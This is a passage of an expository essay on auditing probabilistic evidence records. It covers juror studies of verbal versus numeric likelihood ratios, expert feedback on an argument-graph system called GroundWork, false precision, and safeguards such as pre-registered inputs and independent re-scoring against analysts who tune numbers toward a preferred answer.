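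The numbers still had less effect than they should have. Half of the participants answered on a scale where each step multiplied the odds of guilt by about ten. A ratio of a million is 10,000 times a ratio of 100, or four steps higher, but it moved people only 1.1 steps further. The possibility of error would justify some of that gap.

It is less clear whether the wording matters. Thompson and Newman say in their summary that verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence whether the expert gave a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a phrase. But in their main analysis of verdicts, which pools DNA and shoeprints, they found an effect of strength only when the expert gave a random match probability.

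Phrases reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. In the same experiment, 86% of participants who saw a likelihood ratio accepted at least one statement of the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 26% of those who saw a phrase. This may be partly because the fallacious statements looked similar to the numerical testimony. In a different experiment, 64% of participants who read that evidence gave "weak or limited" support to a hypothesis treated it as evidence against the hypothesis, compared with 13% of those who saw a number. Printing the whole verbal scale reduced the figure for phrases to 32%, which supports the Forensic Science Regulator's rule that reports should include the scale.

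These experiments are only a rough guide to auditing, because jurors have to combine a number with their other beliefs mentally, whereas a reviewer can use software. Still, the results suggest that a record should show how each item changes the final probability, not just list likelihood ratios for the reader to multiply.

### GroundWork's experts

GroundWork's designers demonstrated their system in video calls of about an hour with four experts: a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a practising lawyer and an immunologist. They asked how the system compared with the experts' own work.

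All four recognised the parts of the argument graph from their own work. The executive liked being able to accept or reject a single part of an argument instead of a whole answer. The immunologist valued being able to return to an analysis six months later and see what had mattered. The data analyst contrasted the system with a chatbot, saying "a chat is static."

But the graph did not record everything the experts use to judge evidence. Two sources can support the same claim but deserve very different weight. The lawyer considers how recent a ruling is and which court made it, and the immunologist considers whether a paper has been peer reviewed. The data analyst also considers dates, since a text might be from 2026 and its diagram from 2019. A reviewer of the factory file would also need to know more about the certificate than just that it supports a pass.

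The data analyst also worried about being given a ready-made structure, because this analyst learns what is in documents by working through them. The same could be true of reviewers. A reviewer who receives a finished chart of the factory case may check every arrow without learning enough about inspections to realise that there should be a register.

GroundWork's designers found the four experts through their own professional networks and did not compare the system with any other, so the study can't show that GroundWork leads to better conclusions. The French magistrates' charting exercise had no comparison group either. GroundWork's designers warn that a coherent argument structure should be examined and does not prove that the reasoning is sound.

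### False precision and convenient numbers

A detailed calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. The factory network's result, 0.516, has three decimal places, but a plausible change in the rate of concealment changes the first one. The record should still include the unrounded figure so the reviewer can check the calculation. The reply to the user should say only that, given the documents, the chances are about even.

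It is harder to detect numbers that somebody chose to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose the analyst would like the answer to be "passed" and makes four changes:

| Input | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a pass | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of concealment after a fail | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of the inspector's statement after a pass | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of the inspector's statement after a fail | 0.8 | 0.5 |

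Each change is moderate, and an analyst could defend it by itself. Together they raise the probability from 0.52 to 0.91, which is enough for the assistant to answer "passed". A reviewer who repeated the calculation would find no error. Even an honest analyst could make these changes, because numbers that lead to an expected answer can easily seem more reasonable.

One safeguard is to fix the inputs in advance, as the Regulator requires of forensic experts. Before opening the certificate, the analyst would record a dated estimate of how often failing companies conceal the result. If a document raises a possibility that nobody had considered, the analyst has to change the network, and the record should then contain both versions, the answer from each and the reason for the change. Dates can't prevent cheating by someone who has already read the documents or tried out the calculation in private.

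Independent re-scoring protects better against that. A second person assigns the numbers without seeing the first person's numbers or the resulting probability. Morrison and colleagues did something similar in their review. Two of them separately classified each study by the kinds of understanding it tested, then discussed their differences, and a third checked the results. The third was not convinced by the agreed classification of three studies.

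If the two people scoring the factory case put the rate of concealment at 5% and 20%, the analyst should report a range from 0.35 to 0.68 instead of choosing one figure. Their disagreement also shows that the analyst should look for evidence about the rate of concealment. A language model could do the second scoring cheaply, but if it also did the first, agreement between the two would be only weak evidence that they are right, because one model's repeated estimates tend to share the same mistakes, as Bara found.
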